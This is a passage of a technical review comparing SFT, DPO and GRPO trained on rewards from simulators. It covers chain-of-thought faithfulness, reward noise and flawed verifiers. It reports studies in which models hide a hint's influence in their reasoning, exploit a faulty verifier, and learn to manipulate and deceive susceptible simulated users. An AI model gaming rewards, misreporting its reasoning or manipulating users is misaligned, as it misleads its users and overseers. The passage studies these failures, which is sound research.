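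SFT contributed so much because the untrained model hardly ever showed the desired behaviour. If the model switches to the correct answer 94% of the time after unhelpful feedback, four responses to the same feedback will all switch about 78% of the time, and a group with equal rewards gives GRPO no training signal. Imitating another model first made the model produce some responses with the desired behaviour, which GRPO could then make more frequent. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with causal reasoning.

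The comparison between DPO and GRPO is less clear because their training data also differed. DPO trained offline for one epoch on about 2,000 pairs, none of which had generic feedback. GPT-4o-mini wrote the chosen responses and the student model wrote the rejected ones, a combination that did poorly in the programming experiments of Cai and colleagues. GRPO sampled new responses, four at a time, and used all three kinds of feedback.

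GRPO may also have optimised a slightly different goal from the one intended. Do and colleagues gave a reward of 1 or -1 after targeted feedback and 0.5 or -0.5 after the other two kinds, so that the average reward would be proportional to their score. But all responses in a GRPO group answer the same feedback, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the halving. If their version includes this division, as standard GRPO does, it gave discouraging unwarranted switches twice the intended weight relative to encouraging warranted ones. A developer can keep such weights by leaving out the division or by applying the weights after calculating the advantages.

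## Rewards from a simulator that predicts the model's answers

Do and colleagues trained a policy to act as a student. A simulator can also stand in for a reader who tries to predict the policy's answers. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to learn why the models answered as they did. The text can sound convincing but omit what determined the answer. Under the simulatability test, an explanation is good if it helps a second model, the simulator, predict what the first model will answer when the input changes. Developers can run this test without knowing the true explanation, because they can check the prediction against the first model's actual answer to the changed input.

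### From a prediction to a reward

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* gives an example about a man who sets fire to waste paper in a restaurant. The model must choose whether he is guilty of arson because he had an unlawful purpose (A) or because he was reckless (B). A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answers A, but it answers B if the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. Before training, the model gives legal arguments for B in its reasoning, so a reader would expect it to answer B without the hint too. After training, the model argues for A and then adds, "I will defer to his judgment and change my answer", so a simulator that reads the reasoning can predict that the model would answer A without the hint.

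The reward depends on whether the simulator's prediction is right. Rewarding every mention of the professor would not work, because on many questions the hint makes no difference. The table shows the four cases for a model that answers B when it sees the hint. The fourth column comes from a second simulator, which sees the question and the answer but not the reasoning.

| Answer without the hint | Reasoning with the hint | Prediction from the reasoning | Prediction without the reasoning | Effect of training |
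|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | favours A, then defers to the professor | A, right | B, wrong | raises, weight 5 |
| A | argues only for B | B, wrong | B, wrong | lowers |
| B | argues only for B | B, right | B, right | raises |
| B | favours A, then defers to the professor | A, wrong | B, right | lowers, weight 5 |

Hase and Potts give extra weight to the first and last cases, where the reasoning itself makes the prediction right or wrong.

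This reward can change the answers as well as the reasoning. In the first row, training raises the probability of the whole response, including the decision to follow the professor. With a weight of 5, hints swayed the larger models about as often as before training. Hase and Potts warn that a higher weight can make a model follow hints more often, and they found that a lower weight can make it follow hints less. They want the model's reasoning to show when it defers to a professor, but they don't try to stop it from deferring.

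A DPO pair largely avoids this side effect if both responses give the same answer, because they then differ mainly in their reasoning. A GRPO group may contain both answers. A response that ignores the hint and answers A is easy to predict and earns the reward, so GRPO could make the model more predictable partly by making it less suggestible.

### An early version of the reward

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had already trained a model on a simulator's predictions. Their simulator predicted the answer to the original question, not a changed one, so an explanation could succeed simply by stating the answer. To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty for what the simulator could guess from the explanation alone:

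$$r=\alpha\,p(\hat y\mid x,e)-(1-\alpha)\,p(\hat y\mid e)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the simulator gives to the model's answer $\hat y$, $x$ is the question and $e$ is the explanation. With $\alpha=0.5$, an explanation that just states the answer might give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, for a reward of 0.005. One that helps only when combined with the question might give 0.90 and 0.40, for a reward of 0.25.

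The models, based on the small T5-Base, first learned to imitate human explanations. Hase and colleagues then added the simulator's reward in two ways. One was REINFORCE, the policy gradient that uses raw rewards, and the other passed an approximate gradient back through the simulator. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added to the simulator's accuracy, giving equal weight to explanations that reveal the answer and those that don't.

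| Explanation based on | Task | Imitation only | With REINFORCE | With approximate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Logical entailment | -15.8 | -10.8 | -10.1 |
| Question | Common sense | -7.1 | -5.0 | -6.3 |
| Question and answer | Logical entailment | 4.3 | -0.6 | 3.0 |
| Question and answer | Common sense | -1.3 | -9.2 | 3.1 |

REINFORCE did better than imitation in two cases and worse in the other two. Hase and colleagues urge caution about these results because training was unstable. Only one of the four changes from the approximate gradient was statistically significant. REINFORCE did not compare a group of explanations, so its poor results are weak evidence about GRPO.

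### Contrasting faithful and unfaithful reasoning

The 2026 method, counterfactual simulation training, adds a way to create good examples. When the simulator predicts wrongly, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning but keeps the answer. It tries up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. The rewritten version becomes the positive example $y^+$ and the original the negative example $y^-$, much like a chosen and a rejected response in DPO. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, the loss is

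$$L=-R\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\lambda R\log\big(1-\pi(y^-\mid x)\big)$$

where $R$ is the weight from the first table and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The first term is weighted SFT. The second lowers the probability of the unfaithful reasoning, without DPO's reference model.

As written, the second term has almost no effect on long text. Its gradient gives the negative example a weight of $-\lambda R\,\pi(y^-\mid x)/(1-\pi(y^-\mid x))$, and a 150-token response with an average probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about one in seven million. The negative example matters much more if the code applies the penalty to each token separately, as this type of loss usually does. Hase and Potts found little difference between $\lambda$ values of 0.1, 0.4 and 1, which may mean that the unfaithful reasoning contributed little.

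One of their experiments comes close to comparing SFT with a contrastive method. It trained the model to imitate all the faithful reasoning with equal weight, without negative examples or the full method's extra weight on reasoning that changes the prediction. This worked less well than the full method, but either change could explain the difference.

They also tested verbalization fine-tuning, an SFT method by Turpin and colleagues. It rewrites reasoning that fails to mention an influential hint and trains the model to imitate the result. On general-knowledge questions, it improved the main score by 5 points, compared with 27 for counterfactual simulation training. That score is

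$$\sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers detected}\times(1-\text{false alarm rate})}$$

and a model that blames the hint every time scores zero. The two methods differ in how they select and rewrite examples as well as in their losses, so the 22-point gap doesn't measure the value of negative examples.

Counterfactual simulation training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions, averaged over five runs. On logical entailment, the simulator detected 12% of hint-driven answers before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. Instructions alone helped much less. The best prompt, which told the Qwen model exactly how the test worked, raised its score by 11 points, compared with 36 from training.

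These gains depend on the kind of change. Training raised the score from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Hints against an answer also swayed the Qwen model, and it fitted those training examples perfectly, but it failed to generalise.

When another language model wrote the changed questions, for example by asking about a different object or reversing the question, simulator accuracy rose by only about 2 points. In two of the four datasets, the improvement came from changes in the model's answers, not from better reasoning. A further experiment suggests that the gain was small partly because the model couldn't explain its reliance on a feature without knowing which feature would change. Hase and Potts put the hint only in the changed question, so the model had to describe in advance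 how a hint would affect it, and it ended up guessing which of several hints to discuss.

### Rewriting compared with more samples

Hase and Potts also tested what they call pure reinforcement learning. It uses the same reward but takes eight samples per question and never rewrites them. The other version takes one sample and rewrites it if necessary.

| | One sample with rewriting | Eight samples without rewriting |
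|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a score of 78% | 2 hours | more than 10 hours |
| Score on unfamiliar hints | 81% | about 67% |
| Average length after training (137 words before) | 133 words | 187 words |

They chose conditions that favoured the version without rewriting. That version did very badly with most simulators, so they used one that reasons before it predicts. The reasoning probably grew longer because longer samples tended to be more faithful, so training reinforced length as well as faithfulness.

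This comparison tests the effect of where the good examples come from, not the effect of GRPO's weights. Before training, the model revealed a hint's influence 12% of the time on the entailment questions. Even if that rate were the same for every question, eight samples would all omit the influence about 36% of the time. Rewriting supplies an example that reveals it, and succeeded almost every time on questions with hints.

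Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem for the broader set of changed questions. In typical figures from Hase and Potts, 75% of single responses are faithful, but only 85% of questions have at least one faithful response among eight. If failures were independent, nearly every question would have one, so the failures must cluster on certain questions. Rewriting produces a faithful response for about half of these questions. In this setting, Hase and Potts combine rewriting with 16 samples per question.

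### GRPO on a model's description of itself

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) used a version of GRPO to train models to describe their own behaviour. In the first of two experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and to state the probability of heads for 50 of them. GRPO then trained it to state the probability for 40 others, using only its own sequences as evidence.

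For each coin, the model wrote ten candidate probabilities. If its own sequence had $h$ heads and $t$ tails, a stated probability $p$ earned

$$r=\frac{h\log p+t\log(1-p)}{h+t}$$

This reward is highest when $p$ matches the share of heads. With 70 heads and 30 tails, stating 0.7 gets a reward of -0.61, 0.5 gets -0.69 and 0.2 gets -1.19. In a group of these three answers, the advantages are +0.86, +0.54 and -1.40. GRPO therefore reinforces even the mediocre guess of 0.5 until better guesses raise the group's average reward above -0.69.

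Pres and colleagues measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect statements and 0 for a model that states the average bias for every coin. GRPO raised $R^2$ against the model's own sequences from -0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 training coins, and $R^2$ reached 0.64 on ten coins not used in training. A model that learned the true probabilities of the 40 coins by SFT scored 0.62 on the same ten. The simulator's reward therefore generalised about as well as direct supervision, at least in one run with ten test coins. SFT did far better on the 40 training coins, where it had seen the answers.

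In the second experiment, Pres and colleagues asked the model to state a rule for when it refuses requests, such as those involving discrimination or personal information. They first tried to make language models predict the response from the rule, but the probabilities varied too little to guide training, and the models tended to judge whether a response was good instead of applying the rule. They then asked eight differently prompted copies of the Llama model whether the response complied with the rule. This is easier to judge, but a vague rule can pass because many responses comply with it.

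GRPO with groups of eight made the descriptions much more predictive. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted whether the policy would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. Compared with having no description, the descriptions increased Gemini's errors by 9% before training and cut them by 81% afterwards. In a separate test, Gemini wrote requests that the policy should refuse according to its description, and the share the policy refused rose from 36% before training to 92% afterwards.

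The second test became easier as the descriptions changed. The trained model often replaced a broad promise with a short list of extreme harms. For instance, its rule for requests about human control over AI prohibited instructions for credit-card hacking and physical violence. Most models would refuse a request built from that rule. The rule is accurate, but it has little to do with control over AI. The 400 fixed requests avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that the descriptions became more informative.

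The same reward can instead train the model's behaviour to match the description. Training this way reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%, and the descriptions increased Gemini's prediction errors by 29%. A high consistency reward can therefore come from better explanations or from different behaviour, depending on which the developer allows to change.

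### Imitating explanations of unexpected behaviour

In the experiments with planted hints and coins, the model's behaviour has one known cause. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, a Gemma model misdescribed a function's output in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after an investigating model renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers used thousands of such investigations to train two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters.

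Karvonen and colleagues used the data for two kinds of SFT. In the first, the model answered yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour. Resampling had already established the right answer. Both models improved substantially on new investigations and predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same conversation. In a smaller comparison, a different model trained on the same data predicted the original model's behaviour as well as the original model did, so the skill didn't seem to depend on special access to the model's workings.

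In the second kind, the model imitated the investigator's full explanation of the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues then planted hints and asked the model why it had given its answer. The table shows how often the model gave the hint as its reason, both when the hint had changed the answer and when the hint had made little or no difference.

| Model | User's opinion, mattered | User's opinion, didn't matter | Exam hint, mattered | Exam hint, didn't matter |
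|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| 8B, after | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| 397B, before | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| 397B, after | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |

The smaller model learned to attribute its answers to hints, but not to distinguish the hints that affected its answers from those that didn't. The larger model partly learned this distinction, but it also attributed its answers to irrelevant hints far more often than before.

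On new investigations, five simulators predicted the effect of edits with and without the trained model's explanations. The explanations improved the weakest simulators' predictions but misled the strongest simulators. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to explanations that were specific and confident but often wrong. Strong simulators already predicted well from the conversation alone, so they had less to gain from the explanations and could be misled by wrong ones. The model's explanations from before training helped none of the five simulators.

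This is weaker evidence against best-response SFT than it may seem, because no simulator had selected the training explanations from several attempts by the model. They came from an investigation, and for the 8-billion-parameter model, a much stronger model had written them. Karvonen and colleagues used simulators only to evaluate the explanations, not to reward them. If a developer did use such a reward, the choice of simulator would matter, because a weak one would have scored these explanations as an improvement and a strong one as worse than no explanation.

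## How simulator error affects each signal

A simulator can make random or systematic errors. With random error, the same response gets different scores from run to run, for example because the simulated user is impatient in one conversation and patient in the next. This error averages out over many runs. With systematic error, the simulator rewards the wrong thing every time, for example if the simulated user accepts any speech that is long enough. More runs make the average score more precise but do not remove this error.

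### What each method learns from luck

Suppose the policy writes eight equally good responses, and each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest and lowest scores then differ by about 2.85 on average, entirely because of that error. The table shows the average error at each rank and the weight each method gives the response at that rank.

| Rank | Average error | Best-response SFT | DPO, first step, β = 0.1 | GRPO, average |
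|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.42 | 1 | +0.05 | +1.58 |
| 2 | +0.85 | 0 | 0 | +0.94 |
| 3 | +0.47 | 0 | 0 | +0.52 |
| 4 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 | +0.17 |
| 5 | -0.15 | 0 | 0 | -0.17 |
| 6 | -0.47 | 0 | 0 | -0.52 |
| 7 | -0.85 | 0 | 0 | -0.94 |
| 8 | -1.42 | 0 | -0.05 | -1.58 |

When the responses in a group are equally good and their rewards differ only because of simulator error, all three methods still take a full-sized step. None of them depends on the scale of the rewards, so they would weight the responses the same way if the error were a hundred times smaller.

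With fresh samples, these steps cancel on average because every response is equally likely to be favored by chance, but they still make training noisier. Offline training is more vulnerable because it may repeat the same accidental ranking for several epochs and learn it.

Averaging $k$ independent runs per response divides the standard deviation of the error by $\sqrt{k}$. Four runs would halve the gap between best and worst to 1.42, and three runs, the number CollabLLM uses, would reduce it to 1.64. Averaging helps when the responses differ in quality, but these are equally good, so their ranking would still be due to luck and the weights in the table wouldn't change.

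Suppose instead that the eight responses differ in true quality, also with a standard deviation of 1, and that quality and error are both normally distributed.

| Runs per response | True quality of the top scorer, above average | True gap between best and worst scorer | Correlation of score and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 2.01 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 2.55 | 0.89 |
| No error | 1.42 | 2.85 | 1 |

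With one simulator run, SFT and DPO each keep 71% of the quality difference they would have had without error. The correlation between GRPO's advantages and quality also falls to 71% of its error-free value. Under these assumptions, random error gives no reason to prefer one method to another.

Simulator error is a reason to prefer widely separated pairs for DPO. With one run per response, a random pair from this group has the wrong label 25% of the time, compared with about 4% for the best-worst pair. In experiments with more reliable rewards, training went poorly when the rejected response was the worst of hundreds of samples, but a group of eight rarely contains a response that extreme.

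A developer who can run the simulator 32 times per prompt can score many responses once or fewer responses repeatedly. If simulator error and response quality have the same standard deviation, the top scorer among 32 responses scored once is expected to be 1.46 standard deviations above average in quality, compared with 1.27 for eight responses scored four times each. If the error is twice as large, the figures are 0.93 and 1.01. Repeated runs therefore improve the selection mainly when the simulator is very noisy, though they also save the computation needed to write extra responses.

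### Small differences and simulated personas

Dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO sensitive to tiny differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example with eight rewards, seven equal and one slightly higher. However small the gap is, the advantages are +2.47 for the higher reward and -0.35 for the others, the same as if one response were right and seven wrong. (The paper uses the sample standard deviation, which puts these values slightly closer to zero than the formula above would.) *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, the squared error of GRPO's step has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

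One remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved performance when rewards were graded and noisy, but made little difference in mathematics, where rewards were exact. Without the division, however, the step size depends on the simulator's units, and prompts with widely spread scores have the most influence.

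Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PB-GRPO*, estimate the scale from several prompts at once. Their policy talks with 128 simulated people who have 32 kinds of hidden preference, such as wanting sympathy and no advice. Four people share each preference but differ in personality and situation. For response $i$ to person $q$ in preference group $k$, the advantage is

$$A_{q,i}=\frac{r_{q,i}-\mu_q}{\sigma_k}$$

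where $\mu_q$ is the mean reward for that person and $\sigma_k$ is the spread around those means across everyone in the preference group. Suppose the rewards lie 0.01 above and below the mean for one person and 0.3 above and below it for another. Standard GRPO gives advantages of ±1 in both cases. With a shared scale they become about ±0.05 and ±1.41, so the conversations that hardly differed have little influence.

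After this training, a 7-billion-parameter policy satisfied the hidden preference in 63.8% of conversations with 100 new personas, compared with 54.6% after standard GRPO. REINFORCE++, which normalises rewards across the whole batch, reached 38.5%. Wang, Yin and colleagues report one training run per method, and Claude Sonnet 4 both played the user and judged the conversation. The nine-point gain over GRPO is promising but may not carry over to human users.

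DPO and best-response SFT avoid part of this problem if they compare only responses to the same persona, because a simulated person who gives everyone high scores then has no extra influence.

### Giving every response the same random events

Some random error comes from events that the developer controls, such as which tool fails during an agent's task. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) tested GRPO with the same events for every attempt in a group. The agent, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, handled customer requests in a simulated back office. Each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as an outage or out-of-date data. The program tied each random draw to a particular event, such as the second time the agent tried to read a certain order, so attempts that took different routes still met the same fault when they reached the same event.

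Let $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$ be the part of the reward variance that the random events explain and $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ the rest. The variance of the difference between two attempts' rewards is

$$2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}}+\sigma^2_{\text{pol}})\ \text{with separate events},\qquad 2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}\ \text{with shared events}$$

At the start of training, the events explained 33% to 38% of the variance, so sharing them removed about a third of it from each comparison.

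Reducing the noise in reward comparisons doesn't always reduce the noise in training steps. In Sakib's counterexample, a policy picks a right or a wrong action with equal probability, and the grader marks 10% of successes as failures. Sharing the grader's errors within a group of eight lowers the variance of the reward differences by 9% but makes the variance of the training step 2.2 times as large, because a shared error marks every success in the group as a failure. The group then produces no step, while a group without an error produces its full step.

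Sharing the grading error does help when all eight attempts succeed, because all eight rewards stay equal and GRPO correctly learns nothing from them. With separate errors, such a group has a 57% chance of showing a difference that isn't real. If the grader wrongly fails one attempt, that attempt gets an advantage of -2.47 and the others get +0.35.

Sakib trained three pairs of models for each kind of noise. Under tool faults, the models with shared events ended at 66.8% success on average and the others at 61.8%. The models with shared events led by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points in the three pairs. Their average success over all of training was higher in only two of the three pairs, which did not meet the criterion Sakib had registered in advance. With grading errors, the difference over training was 0.3 points (95% interval -2.9 to +3.3). Sharing had little room to help there, because models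 trained with separate grading errors scored 88.0% on an error-free test, against 89.9% for models trained without errors.

Sharing events also raised the proportion of groups with equal rewards under tool faults, from about 13% with separate events to 52–54%. A single shared outage can make all eight attempts fail.

Sakib tested only GRPO. DPO should benefit for the same reason, because an attempt might otherwise be rejected because it hit an outage. When a language model plays the user, a developer can keep the persona and hidden goal the same across attempts, but the user's words will still depend on what the assistant writes.

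### Groups with equal rewards

When every response in a group gets the same reward, GRPO has no gradient and DPO has no valid pair, because both learn from differences in reward between responses. SFT can still train on such a group, which is reasonable if every response is correct but not if all are equally bad.

Such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses adding artificial responses with a reward of zero to the all-correct groups so that GRPO can use them. One added failure gives each of eight correct answers an advantage of +0.33, so GRPO imitates them much as SFT would. Adding more failures raises this advantage, but the paper found that larger advantages did not improve performance.

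A graded reward can separate responses that a right-or-wrong reward treats as equal. In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a checker for physics solutions. It turns the model's derivation into a program and runs about seven tests on it, such as whether energy is conserved and whether the answer changes correctly when an input changes. The score is the share of tests passed. In GRPO training with groups of eight, all eight responses received the same reward in 29.9% of groups when only the final answers counted. Adding the checker's score cut this to 9.3%. Among responses in groups where every answer was wrong, 64.1% now received some credit.

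More differences between rewards help only if they rank the responses correctly. The checker wrongly rejected 4.9% of the correct solutions that ran successfully, and its false-positive rate was 15.8%. Most often, false positives occurred because its tests didn't cover a mistake in the final simplification. Yang, Liu and colleagues therefore kept a small reward for the final answer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on both rewards solved 45.3% of the test questions, compared with 32.8% for one trained on final answers alone. The two models had also learned from differently structured solutions before GRPO, so fewer ties can't explain the whole difference.

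### Errors that more runs cannot remove

Random mistakes can become systematic when a reward model learns from them. The trained model repeats its mistakes each time it scores the same response, so averaging repeated scores doesn't help. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) trained reward models on preference labels and used them to pick the best of several responses. With more responses to choose from, the true quality of the chosen one could fall even as its score rose. This effect was more pronounced when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

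GRPO can exploit a systematic error quickly. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the verifier accepted some wrong answers, many of which the policy already gave before GRPO began. At that point, the verifier accepted 69.5% of the policy's answers, but only 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds and a total of 320 sampled responses, it accepted 99.4% of the answers, and 2.2% of the answers were correct. All five training runs had similar results.

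### The same algorithm with a different simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of simulated user affects the trained assistant. They trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, keeping the judges and their instructions fixed. In one version, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model role-played the user from a prompt. In another, they first fine-tuned the same Qwen model on messages that real people sent to chatbots. The table shows the judges' scores out of 100 with each simulated user, and how often people preferred the trained assistant to the original.

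| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the score with that user by 20 points, but the 283 human participants, who were doing writing tasks, had no measurable preference for the trained model. Several comparisons of SFT, DPO and policy gradients tested models with the same kind of simulated user used in training, so some of the differences between methods may come from how well each one fitted the simulator.

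A larger model improved the fine-tuned simulated user but did not fix the role-playing one. When the fine-tuned user grew from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the assistant's win rate over the original rose from 68.4% to 75.0% on WildBench, a test built from real conversations.

In October 2026, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues found much smaller differences between simulators in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, using an outside judge to supply the reward. The share of WildBench requirements the assistant met rose from 28.8% to 39.8% with a prompted simulator, 40.6% with a fine-tuned one, and 41.1% with one also trained to write down its private opinion of each reply. When the last simulator's own ratings replaced the judge, the share was 41.4% and training took less than half the computation. The reported spread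 of up to one point comes from repeated answers by the same trained model, not from repeated training.

The opening message may explain part of the disagreement. Naous and colleagues began every training conversation with a real person's message, even when a prompted model played the rest of the user's part. The role-playing user in the table generated its own opening messages. When Suh and colleagues gave it real ones, the assistant trained with it met 56.6% of the WildBench requirements, up from 53.6%. This closed three of the eight points between that assistant and the one trained with the fine-tuned user.

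Making a simulator more predictable can make it easier to exploit. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a simulated user whose wording varied little earned higher rewards, and sooner, but it performed worse when a different language model played the user. Some of the variation between runs reflects real differences between people. Averaging over several varied conversations keeps that variation in the reward, whereas a simulator that always replies the same way removes it.

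*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the simulated student used to compute a chess tutor's reward. The tutor comments on a player's mistake, the simulated student picks a new move, and the reward depends on how much better that move is. The student was GPT-5.4 in one version and a small model trained on real players' games in the other. Eight competitive players then assessed the tutors' comments.

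| Tutor | Comments without a misleading error | Guidance, out of 5 | Personalisation, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GRPO with GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| GRPO with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a score for teaching style, which the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. The first and third columns measure nearly the same things, so the large gains there may have little to do with a more realistic student. The drop from 75.7% to 71.6% is only three of 74 assessments. Even so, a reward based on the next move alone does not penalize a tutor for a false explanation that leads to a good move.

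### Simulators that don't need the explanation

A simulator that reads an explanation and predicts a model's answers can be right without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label new examples. The classifier was right on half of the examples and wrong on the other half, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Simulators that saw only a task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes on those datasets without any explanation. Adding explanations usually changed the predictions little.

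Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1" created another problem, because the best-scoring explanation then revealed which name belonged to which label without describing how the classifier worked.

Poché and colleagues used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters to evaluate explanations, and didn't train on the scores. If a developer trained on such scores, a simulator that ignored the explanations would often give the whole group the same reward. The model would then learn nothing from GRPO or DPO, and SFT would train it to imitate an arbitrary explanation. If explanations that leaked the label scored higher, all three methods would reinforce the leak. Hase and Potts reduce the first problem by giving extra weight to cases where the reasoning changes the prediction.

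### Which method exploits a flawed simulator most

No published study seems to have trained best-response SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same flawed simulator and measured which one exploits it most. Several similar comparisons use reward models, but give the methods different information. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Dr. GRPO reached a win rate of 55.8% on a summarising task and then fell to 21.0%, while DPO peaked at 52.3% and ended at 49.2%. Dr. GRPO maximised a flawed reward model's score, while DPO learned directly from preference pairs without using that model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that over-optimisation harmed PPO more than DPO, but the two methods' inputs differed in the same way.

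*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used the same flawed reward model for PPO and for picking the best of $n$ responses, which best-response SFT imitates. For the same rise in the flawed score, PPO at first gained less true quality but later reached a higher peak. PPO also moved much further from the starting model. The experiment included neither DPO nor a group-based method.

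Imitating the best responses limits the damage from simulator error only if it isn't repeated, so the number of rounds may matter more than the weights. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses exploit a flaw and always get the top score. The best of eight responses is then an exploit 7.7% of the time. If SFT reproduces that distribution exactly and the developer repeats the process with fresh samples, the share rises to 47% after the second round and 99% after the third.

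*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) offers some evidence for this. Its experiments trained models over several rounds on feedback from simulated users, mainly with KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. The models learned to get good feedback by manipulating the users who were susceptible to it. Preliminary experiments with a form of expert iteration gave similar results. According to the paper, other methods should too, because the cause is the imperfect feedback.
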